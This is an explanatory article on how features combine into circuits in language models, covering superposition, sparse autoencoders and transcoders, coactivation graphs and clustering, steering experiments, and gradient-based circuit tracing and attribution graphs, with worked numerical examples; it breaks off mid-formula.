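# How features combine into shared circuits inside language models

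## Features, circuits and the ways features combine

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does from the activity inside it. In language models, they mainly study features and circuits. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents something recognisable, such as "green" or "France". A circuit is a small set of units, together with the connections between them, that causes a given behaviour. A single feature explains little because most text involves many at once. A sentence about a green wooden door in France, for example, involves a colour, a material, an object and a country. Much of the work of explaining a model is therefore to explain how its features combine, and researchers use "combine" to mean at least four different things.

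### Inside a language model

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers called an embedding vector. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. To predict the next token, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

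Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head takes something from the vector at one token and adds it to the vector at a later one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, using hidden units known as neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the whole update as a sum:

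vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each part of a layer only adds to the running vector at a token position, which is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers "read" from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and "write" to it by adding a vector. Whatever layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds its negative.

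Many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

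Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and these neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Such neurons are a problem for explanations that use the neuron as their basic unit, though it seems the natural choice and some researchers still defend it.

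The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in a tiny model trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually active, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

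Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each of its neighbours. A small negative offset followed by a ReLU can remove that much interference, but not the ambiguity that arises when several features are active together. Take three neighbours A, B and C, with B in the middle. If A and C are both active at strength 1, their sum is the vector that B alone would produce at strength 0.62, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at a time. This is plausible for language, since features such as those for Korean or HTTP requests are inactive on most text, though Elhage and colleagues left open how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

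### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If only a few features are active at a time, a second network can learn to pick them out. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes how active each feature is:

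f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights with one row per feature, while b and bₑ are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those activities:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a vector of length 1, the direction of feature *i*. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which grows in proportion to total feature activity and so favours descriptions that use few features. A larger λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate copy. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activities and stretching the directions. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest activities, setting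 the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They label each one after training, mostly by reading the passages on which it is most active.

A dictionary entry may not count as a feature. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that people can interpret. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, prefer to define it as a unit that cannot be split into simpler independent ones, whether or not people can interpret it. The training objective does not guarantee that an entry meets either definition. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description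 after the fact.

Sparse autoencoders have also had mixed results in practice. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did no better than those built on the model's own activations. They argue that the method works well for discovering unknown concepts but poorly when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Circuit researchers mostly don't know in advance which concepts they will find, which helps explain why they still use learned dictionaries.

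A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the model. It gives no account of how an MLP layer turned its input into its output. A transcoder does, and it needs only one change: it has the same encoder and decoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLP layer computes from *x*, where the autoencoder learns to reproduce *x* itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the training objective as

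‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and ‖z‖₁ is the total feature activity. Each transcoder feature therefore has an encoder vector, which determines what in the residual stream activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. The change seems to cost little in readability. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features and judged each without knowing where it came from. They found 41 of the transcoder features interpretable and 38 of the others, too small a gap to favour either.

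In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. The patched model's top prediction matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those that were easy for the original. This is a strong result for a substitute made of readable parts, but the substitute still misses a lot of what the original does.

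### Circuits and how researchers test them

The idea of a circuit comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks consist of features joined by weights into circuits, and traced examples such as a car detector that responds to windows above and wheels below. The main obstacle they identified was neurons with several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

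Researchers who applied the idea of circuits to language models broadened the term to include attention heads as well as features. One well-known circuit consists of two heads. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second uses that record to continue a sequence that appeared earlier, so the model can correctly complete a surname split into several tokens when it appears again.

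A circuit diagram remains a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the model. Ablation means switching off a unit or group of units to see what changes. Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activity to change the model's output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and they had traced a circuit from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to Austin. When they pushed the "Dallas" features below zero, a stronger intervention than ablation, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland,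 the model answered Sacramento.

Experiments like this are good evidence that the model really takes the intermediate step on that prompt. But they are the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Four meanings of "combine"

Features can combine by adding up in one vector. At the word "box" in "a red wooden box", the residual stream may contain the "red" direction and the "wooden" direction, each multiplied by that feature's activity, plus everything else the model has written there. The features do not affect one another, and a later layer can pick out either one as long as their directions do not overlap too much. In this way, 20 features can cover all 100 combinations of ten colours and ten materials. A model could instead have a separate feature for each colour-material pair. *Distributed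 Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this alternative with coloured shapes.

**Effects across layers.** One feature can act on another in a later layer, as when "Dallas" raises the activity of "Texas". Dunefsky and colleagues calculate the direct effect between two transcoder features at the same token by multiplying the earlier feature's activity by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. If the earlier feature's activity is 2 and the dot product is 0.4, the later feature's input rises by 0.8. A negative dot product lowers that input. The dot product is the same on every prompt, so the effect varies only with the earlier feature's activity. An attention head can also carry the effect to another token, and the size then depends on how strongly the head attends from one token to the other.

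Two features can **jointly trigger a later feature** that neither would trigger alone. Suppose "red" and "wooden" each have strength 1 when present, and a later feature adds them, subtracts 1.5 and passes the result through a ReLU. For a red metal box or a blue wooden box, the result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. For a red wooden box, the result is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the later feature fires at 0.5.

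Whether a feature requires both inputs depends on the amount subtracted and the strength of each input, as well as on the connections. If 0.5 is subtracted instead of 1.5, either property alone makes the feature fire. If 1.5 is subtracted but "red" reaches strength 2, red alone is enough. To find out whether two inputs work jointly, a researcher has to remove them one at a time and observe the later feature.

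Ameisen and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. Inhibiting the features for either final digit suppressed this feature.

A feature that sums its inputs and then applies a threshold can't respond to every set of combinations. If it fires for both "red and wooden" and "blue and metal", it must also fire for at least one of "red and metal" and "blue and wooden". Both pairs of combinations contain the same four inputs, so their sums add up to the same total. If both sums in the first pair exceed the threshold, at least one in the second pair must too. To respond only to the first two combinations, a model needs an intermediate step, such as a separate feature for each combination.

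**Recurring as a group in many prompts.** The first three meanings can all apply to a single prompt, but this one concerns whether the same features appear together across many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuit for all three, so features that are active together on several prompts don't necessarily play the same role in each. A feature can also recur in a very different context. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active on academic citations in which a journal's volume number and founding date implied a year ending in 5. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

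Looking for recurring groups of features by hand, one prompt at a time, does not scale. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin instead took 16,384 transcoder features from each MLP layer of two of Google's small Gemma 3 models and built networks linking features that were active together across a million tokens of web text. These links are correlations. Features for "red" and "wooden" could be active together in thousands of furniture descriptions without either affecting the other.

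## Finding groups of features that fire together

A coactivation graph is a network whose nodes are features and whose links join features that tend to be active together. The networks in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* are one example. Such graphs are easy to build because they need only a record of which features were active on some text. Researchers split the graph into groups, then try to establish whether the features in a group do something jointly. The groups depend heavily on how a study defines "together", which can mean on the same token, across the tokens of one prompt, or somewhere in the same page of text.

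### Building a graph from one prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built a separate graph for each prompt. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, and used existing sparse autoencoders that provide 16,384 features for the residual stream at each layer. A typical prompt states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia in three identical sentences and then begins a fourth, "The capital city of China is". Their procedure has six steps:

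1. Run the prompt and record how active every feature is at every token.
2. In each layer, keep the features that rank among the five most active at any token.
3. Compare each of these with each one kept in the next layer, and link the two if their activity across the prompt's tokens has a correlation above 0.9.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, along with any feature left without a link.
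5. Split the rest into connected components, which are sets of features joined to one another by some chain of links.
6. Ablate each component in turn and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

The correlation in step 3 is Pearson's. For two features with activities aₜ and bₜ at token *t*, and averages ā and b̄, it is

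r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (bₜ − b̄)² ]

Suppose a feature in layer 5 has activities (0, 0, 4, 1) on a four-token prompt. A layer 6 feature with activities (0, 0, 8, 2) is twice as active on every token, so the correlation is 1.0 and the two get a link. Another layer 6 feature has activities (3, 0, 4, 0). Its average is 1.75, and the layer 5 feature's average is 1.25. The numerator is 7.25 and the two sums in the denominator are 10.75 and 12.75, so the correlation is 7.25 / √(10.75 × 12.75), or about 0.62. These two features get no link, even though both are most active on the third token.

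Two features in the same component can still be barely correlated. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C could be as low as 0.62. In a chain of four such links, the features at the two ends could be uncorrelated.

The 1% filter in step 4 removes features that are too general to interpret, but the model depends on them. In preliminary experiments, ablating the very common features made the model's output incoherent. The resulting groups therefore contain only specialised features and omit the general ones that operate alongside them.

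On most prompts, two or three components had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest. For the prompt about China's capital, the model normally gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After Deng and colleagues ablated the component for China, the top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, so the model still named a capital, but the wrong one. After they ablated the component for "capital", the top three tokens were "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%. The components were also stable across prompts. For example, prompts about China's capital and China's currency yielded exactly the same China component.

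### Steering with one group or two

Deng and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers on differently worded prompts that asked a direct question without examples. They ablated the group of features for what the question was about and raised each feature in another group by a fixed fraction of its highest recorded activity. A "concept" here is a country, a word or a verb, and a "relation" is what the prompt asks about it, such as its capital or French translation. An attempt succeeded if the model's answer, limited to five tokens, contained a correct answer to the question they were steering towards.

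| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts (10 countries, 3 relations) | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation (11 words, 3 languages) | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes (8 verbs, 5 relations) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The last column is the most relevant to how features combine. One of these trials used a question about China's currency. With the China and currency groups turned off and the Nigeria and capital groups raised, the model's top answer was Abuja, at 70%, followed by Lagos at 25%. Two groups taken from different prompts thus produced an answer that depends on both. Results for country facts were similar on the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%.

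These rates somewhat overstate how well steering works, because Deng and colleagues tried 20 strengths for each kind of single steering and reported the best, without confirming the choice on a separate set of questions. The choice mattered less for relation steering than for concept steering. On country facts, relation steering succeeded at least 60% of the time at any strength from 10% of maximum activity upwards. Concept steering succeeded 96% of the time at a strength of 10%, but only 54% at 20% and 22% at 25%.

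To find out whether a whole group was necessary, they repeated the country experiments with only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect. Success fell to 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. They conclude that the model spreads a concept over a population of features. However, the single feature still succeeded in most cases, and the comparison has a confound. A group has features in many layers, so steering with it changes the residual stream many times, while steering with the single feature changes it once. Comparing the group with a set of the same size chosen without regard to coactivation would better test whether firing together matters.

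Concept and relation groups are found in different layers. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, as do all the groups for words and verbs. Some country groups, such as the one for China, run through nearly the whole model, while the one for Nigeria is mostly in the early and middle layers. Most relation groups are only in the last quarter to half of the layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete things early and abstract relations later. But they only looked at groups they had selected for their effect on the answer, so they may have missed early features for a word like "capital".

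Ablating a group sometimes reduced accuracy on other questions too. With country groups ablated, the model still correctly answered every verb question, every question about other country facts, and 93% of translation questions. Ablating translation groups left accuracy on the country and verb tasks at 100% but reduced it to 83% on other translations. Ablating verb groups reduced accuracy much more, to 73% on country questions, 64% on translation questions and 63% on other verb questions.

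### Why the verb task failed

The 23% success rate for verb relations is an average of very unequal results. Steering towards "first letter" worked 81% of the time and towards "capitalise" 31%, but it never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. Tuning the steering strength separately for each relation raised "first letter" to 87.5% and "capitalise" to 50%, but the past tense reached only 3.1%, and synonyms and antonyms stayed at zero.

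Deng and colleagues explain this by noting that a working relation group promotes a particular set of words. The Spanish group makes Spanish words more likely, and the capital group makes city names more likely. No such set exists for "synonym", because almost any word is a synonym of something. The past tense has one right answer per verb, but it applies to every verb, so a dedicated group that promotes past-tense words might be inefficient. They think attention heads probably handle such relations, which a search among residual stream features would not isolate.

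The failed outputs support part of this account. When steered towards capitalisation, the model often wrote strings such as "The Word, The Word", which suggests that the group controls a style of writing rather than applying an operation to a particular word. About three-quarters of the failures in verb relation steering were nonsense, including odd tokens and endless repetition. Together with the damage to other tasks, this suggests that the verb groups contain features the model also uses for many other purposes.

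Some of the verb concepts were also poor. Steering towards "like" succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 20% for "sink" and 6% for "possess". When the target was the past tense of "sink", the model sometimes gave "sought" or "slid", so the "sink" group may have partly represented words beginning with *s*.

### What the researchers still chose by hand

The procedure finds components automatically, but researchers chose which ones represented each concept or relation. For countries, they ablated candidate components and picked those whose removal changed the answers most informatively. This failed for the other two tasks, so they merged several components that looked relevant. They then kept only the features common to all prompts about the same country, word or relation, except in the verb task, where a separate group for each verb and relation steered the model better.

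Automatically written feature descriptions were little help. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for "beautiful" included features supposedly about Scotland. Deng and colleagues propose replacing their own judgement with a rule that ranks components by the effect of ablating them, then keeps the parts that recur across prompts. They leave testing this rule to future work, so for now the success rates reflect both the graph and the researchers' choices.

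### Clusters over millions of tokens

Another way to find groups is to count how often features fire on the same token across a large amount of text. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom did this for Gemma 2 2B and for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Unlike Deng and colleagues, they compared features within one layer. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which at least one is active

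If A is active on 100 tokens, B on 50, and both on 40, the score is 40/110, or about 0.36. The division lowers the scores of a few features that are active on such a large share of tokens that they coincide with almost every other feature. A feature active on a million tokens, including all 50 of B's, would score 0.00005 with B. Clarke and colleagues then removed weak links until the largest cluster had no more than 200 features. Many features ended up with no links.

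One cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has eight features, arranged as a hub with seven spokes. Each spoke is active on tokens for one day of the week. GPT-2 has different tokens for "Monday" at the start of a string and "Monday" after a space, and the hub distinguishes them. When a day's token has no space before it, the hub and the spoke for that day are about equally active. The hub seems to be another feature for Tuesday when viewed alone, so its role is clear only when it is viewed with the rest of the cluster. Clarke and colleagues found hubs of the same kind for British versus American spelling and for words ending in "ist" versus "ism".

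A cluster of features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B carries graded information about quantity. Its hub is active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, and two of its spokes respond mainly to "some of" and "all of". Both spokes are active for quantities between these two, and their relative strength tracks the quantity. The phrase tends to be something like "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. About five features can therefore cover many more than five meanings.

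Other clusters seem to reflect ambiguity. In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, five features distinguish "how" in questions, phrases about manner ("how customers can withdraw their funds") and phrases about degree ("how difficult this issue is"). When the text doesn't make the use clear, several of them fire at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about which use is meant.

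It is less clear how much the clusters reflect the model and how much they reflect the dictionary. Clarke and colleagues compared dictionaries of between 768 and 49,152 features trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. In the larger dictionaries, pairs of features fired together less often and clusters were smaller. They suggest that a small dictionary may have room only for "red" and "circle", while a larger one can include a feature for "red circle". The same activity inside the model could then appear as a cluster of two features in one dictionary and as an isolated feature in another.

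The clusters also omit some related features. A Gemma cluster for number words includes "two" to "ten" but not "one", and the GPT-2 Small cluster for months lacks May, though each model's dictionary has a feature for the missing word. Clusters in Gemma were generally harder to interpret, and the features most active on a cluster's texts were often not in the cluster. Clarke and colleagues did not ablate or steer their clusters, so all this evidence is observational.

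Researchers now use clusters of this kind as units of analysis in other work. To study training data, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scored every pair of features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one fired tells you about whether the other did. It kept the top 1% of pairs and discarded clusters of fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters.

### Features that fire together also lie close together

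Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, also compared coactivation with the directions of the features. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the roughly 16,000 features of one layer 12 dictionary. They counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens, a much looser criterion than requiring both to be active on the same token. Of the five measures of coactivation they tried, the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation applied to features recorded as on or off, best matched the geometry.

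When Li and colleagues split the features into two clusters, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Splitting them into three mostly divided the prose cluster into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. This clustering didn't use the features' directions, so Li and colleagues then clustered the same features by the angles between their directions. The two sets of clusters agreed 954 standard deviations better than chance. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's cluster from its direction, beating the same test on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

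Those figures rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how strong the match is. With thousands of features, even a loose relationship can be hundreds of standard deviations from chance. The clusters are also broad. Features for matrices and for probability may both belong to the mathematical cluster because they fire on the same papers, even if they never contribute to the same prediction.

Li and colleagues did not explain why the structure forms. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how a network compresses correlated data. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, overlap between directions mostly caused interference that the network had to filter out. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar small network on real text instead. Its input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and the network had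 to compress that list into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Because "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages, giving them overlapping directions let the network use the presence of one to help recover the other.

A small network that only stored and recovered lists of words formed clear clusters of words by meaning when it had just 200 numbers to store each list. With 800, the clusters weakened, but they came back when training also penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does. The clusters arose from the statistics of text under compression, and no later computation used the words together. If the same happens in language models, two features can fire together and lie close together without being part of a shared circuit.

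### From firing together to working together

A prompt of a few dozen tokens provides very little data for calculating correlations. In the prompts about capitals, "China" appears once. Any two features active only on that token, with activities such as (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 7, 0), have a correlation of exactly 1.0. A threshold of 0.9 therefore cannot separate them, whether they stand for China, Asia or names of countries in general. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) computed correlations between adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens and still warned that a correlation might be spurious when two features had fired together fewer than ten times.

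Features in different layers can also fire together because they represent the same information, and using more text would not remove this problem. A layer's output usually stays in the residual stream, so the dictionaries for successive layers may each contain a feature for the same direction. Balcells and colleagues traced features related to panic through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. Such correlations reflect information being carried forward rather than features interacting. Estimates of how common this is vary. Balcells and colleagues, who required a correlation of at least 0.95, found that fewer than half of the features in a layer had such a counterpart in the next. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features stayed relatively unchanged across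 layers.

A China group that spans 20 layers may therefore contain far fewer than 20 distinct things. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues fits this reading. They repeated the translation task with transcoders, which capture what each MLP adds and so would be less likely to pick up the same stored direction repeatedly. They had to lower the correlation threshold to 0.7, and steering from one language to another succeeded only 27% of the time. Persistence could explain these results, but so could gaps in what the transcoders capture. On some prompts, ablating nearly all of the most active transcoder features left the answer unchanged, which Deng and colleagues attribute partly to information the transcoders missed.

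Correlation can also miss features that belong together. The features for Monday and Tuesday belong to one family but should almost never fire on the same token. If each is active on 1% of tokens and they never overlap, their correlation is about −0.01, nearly the same as for two unrelated features. The weekday features that Clarke and colleagues found form a cluster because the hub feature fires with each of them.

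Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tried to recover such families with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature *i* has a state sᵢ of +1 if active and −1 if not, and the probability of a whole pattern of activity is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the association between features *i* and *j* after controlling for all the other features. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Grouping features by strong couplings of either sign can therefore put alternatives that rarely fire together in the same group.

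Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: three each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and the probability that one feature fires given that another does separated the three families most clearly. Pearson correlation and the angle between feature directions failed to separate them. The result for angles is consistent with Li and colleagues, who found that features that fire together are close in direction only when the clusters are coarse. The test was small, but the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary without labels. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because many dictionary features respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

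Unlike these measures, ablation tests whether a group affects the model's answer. If switching the group off changes the answer in a predictable way, something in the group affects it. This is strong evidence against pure coincidence, and it distinguishes the groups of Deng and colleagues from a list of correlated features. But it does not show that every member contributes. If only one of ten features affects the answer and the other nine merely fire alongside it, ablating all ten has the same effect as ablating that one. Being active on the right text is also a poor guide to a feature's influence. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activity best matched a concept in the input were often relatively ineffective at steering the output towards it.

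Ablating a whole group also doesn't show whether its members act on one another. Testing that requires switching off one feature and measuring the other. Balcells and colleagues did this for pairs in adjacent layers and found that the correlation between two features was only weakly related to the size of the effect. They also looked for features that seemed to require two inputs. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names linked to Estonia. The Estonia feature may need both inputs, but the same pattern would appear if only one mattered and the other always accompanied it.

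Once researchers have circuits to compare, they can instead group features by what they do. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) took circuits for similar tasks, merged features with similar roles into supernodes, and grouped the features that repeatedly ended up in the same supernode. For circuits that continue a rising sequence, this produced one group that detects an opening bracket and another that detects repeated context.

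## Tracing a circuit from feature to feature on one prompt

Coactivation shows which features were active together, but not which of them caused the model's answer. To find the causes, researchers work backwards from the answer. They estimate how much each active feature contributed to the output and to other features, then discard the features with little effect. Researchers build sparse feature circuits this way using sparse autoencoders, usually averaging over many examples of one task, while they build attribution graphs using transcoders, for a single prompt.

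### Estimating effects from gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested the autoencoder method on subject-verb agreement, where a model has to match a verb such as "is" or "are" to its subject. They used Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each prompt they measured the model's preference for the plural:

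m = log P("are") − log P("is")

They used autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. An autoencoder never copies a vector exactly, so they treated the remainder as one extra unit, called an error node. Because the features and the error node add up to the original vector, the model behaves exactly as before, but researchers can change one feature at a time.

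To measure a feature's effect exactly, they would run the model on "The teacher" with that feature set to its activity on "The teachers", and record how far *m* moves. That takes a separate run for every feature. Gradients give a much cheaper estimate:

effect ≈ ∂m/∂a × (a_plural − a_singular)

Here *a* is the feature's activity, and the gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which *m* changes as *a* changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all features at once. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has activity 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the gradient is 0.5. The estimated effect is 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 4.5.

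The estimate can be badly wrong if a later unit has a threshold. Suppose *m* depends on the feature through ReLU(a − 1). Raising *a* from 0 to 3 then raises *m* by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activities, a method called integrated gradients. In the ReLU example, seven of the ten points lie above the threshold, so the average gradient is 0.7 and the estimate is 2.1.

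They averaged the estimates over many prompt pairs and kept the features above a threshold. A similar calculation gave the strength of each connection between features.

### How small the circuits are

Marks and colleagues tested a circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

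In this formula, m(nothing) is the score when every unit is fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia, and about 500 did so in Gemma. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 units in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half the performance. The comparison favours the features, because an error node counts as a single unit but can carry a vector of unexplained information. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The scores also exclude the first third of each circuit, where features respond to words that differ between the prompts used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

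The reverse test is more convincing. Ablating only a few of a circuit's features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The circuits that people interpreted were less complete. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, few enough to label by hand. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. About four-fifths of the performance therefore depends on parts outside the labelled circuit. The circuits still describe a sensible mechanism. Some features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative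 clause ends, and the information about number moves to that point.

Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds circuits without anyone choosing a task. It uses an earlier clustering method to group text by narrow model behaviours, such as predicting "to" before an infinitive, a comma in a date, or the next number after "Part 1, Part 2, Part 3", then computes a circuit for each cluster. Because the examples are not paired with contrasting ones, the pipeline compares each feature's activity with zero. It also sums effects over token positions because the texts do not line up word for word. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, but people still have to interpret each one.

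The features can be useful even when the full mechanism is unclear. In one application, the researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from text in which gender was perfectly correlated with profession. Human judges then picked out the circuit features irrelevant to the task, and ablating them made the classifier depend less on gender.

### Building an attribution graph

Sparse autoencoders describe the activity on either side of an MLP, so the effect of one feature on another still has to pass through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this approximation with transcoders. They build on the method of Dunefsky and colleagues, who extended paths backwards one step at a time and kept only those with the largest contributions. An attribution graph takes six steps:

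1. Run the model on a prompt and replace its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The new MLP output at layer ℓ is ŷ_ℓ = Σₖ≤ℓ Wₖ→ℓ aₖ, where aₖ lists the activities of layer *k*'s features and Wₖ→ℓ contains the vectors they write to layer ℓ.
2. At every layer and token, add an error node equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. The patched model now gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
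3. Freeze attention, so that each head keeps looking where it looked in the original run. Freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream between layers too.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that matter little to the output.
6. Group features with similar roles into supernodes.

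Step 3 makes the calculation in step 4 exact. With attention and rescaling frozen, everything between two features consists of multiplications by fixed numbers and additions. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

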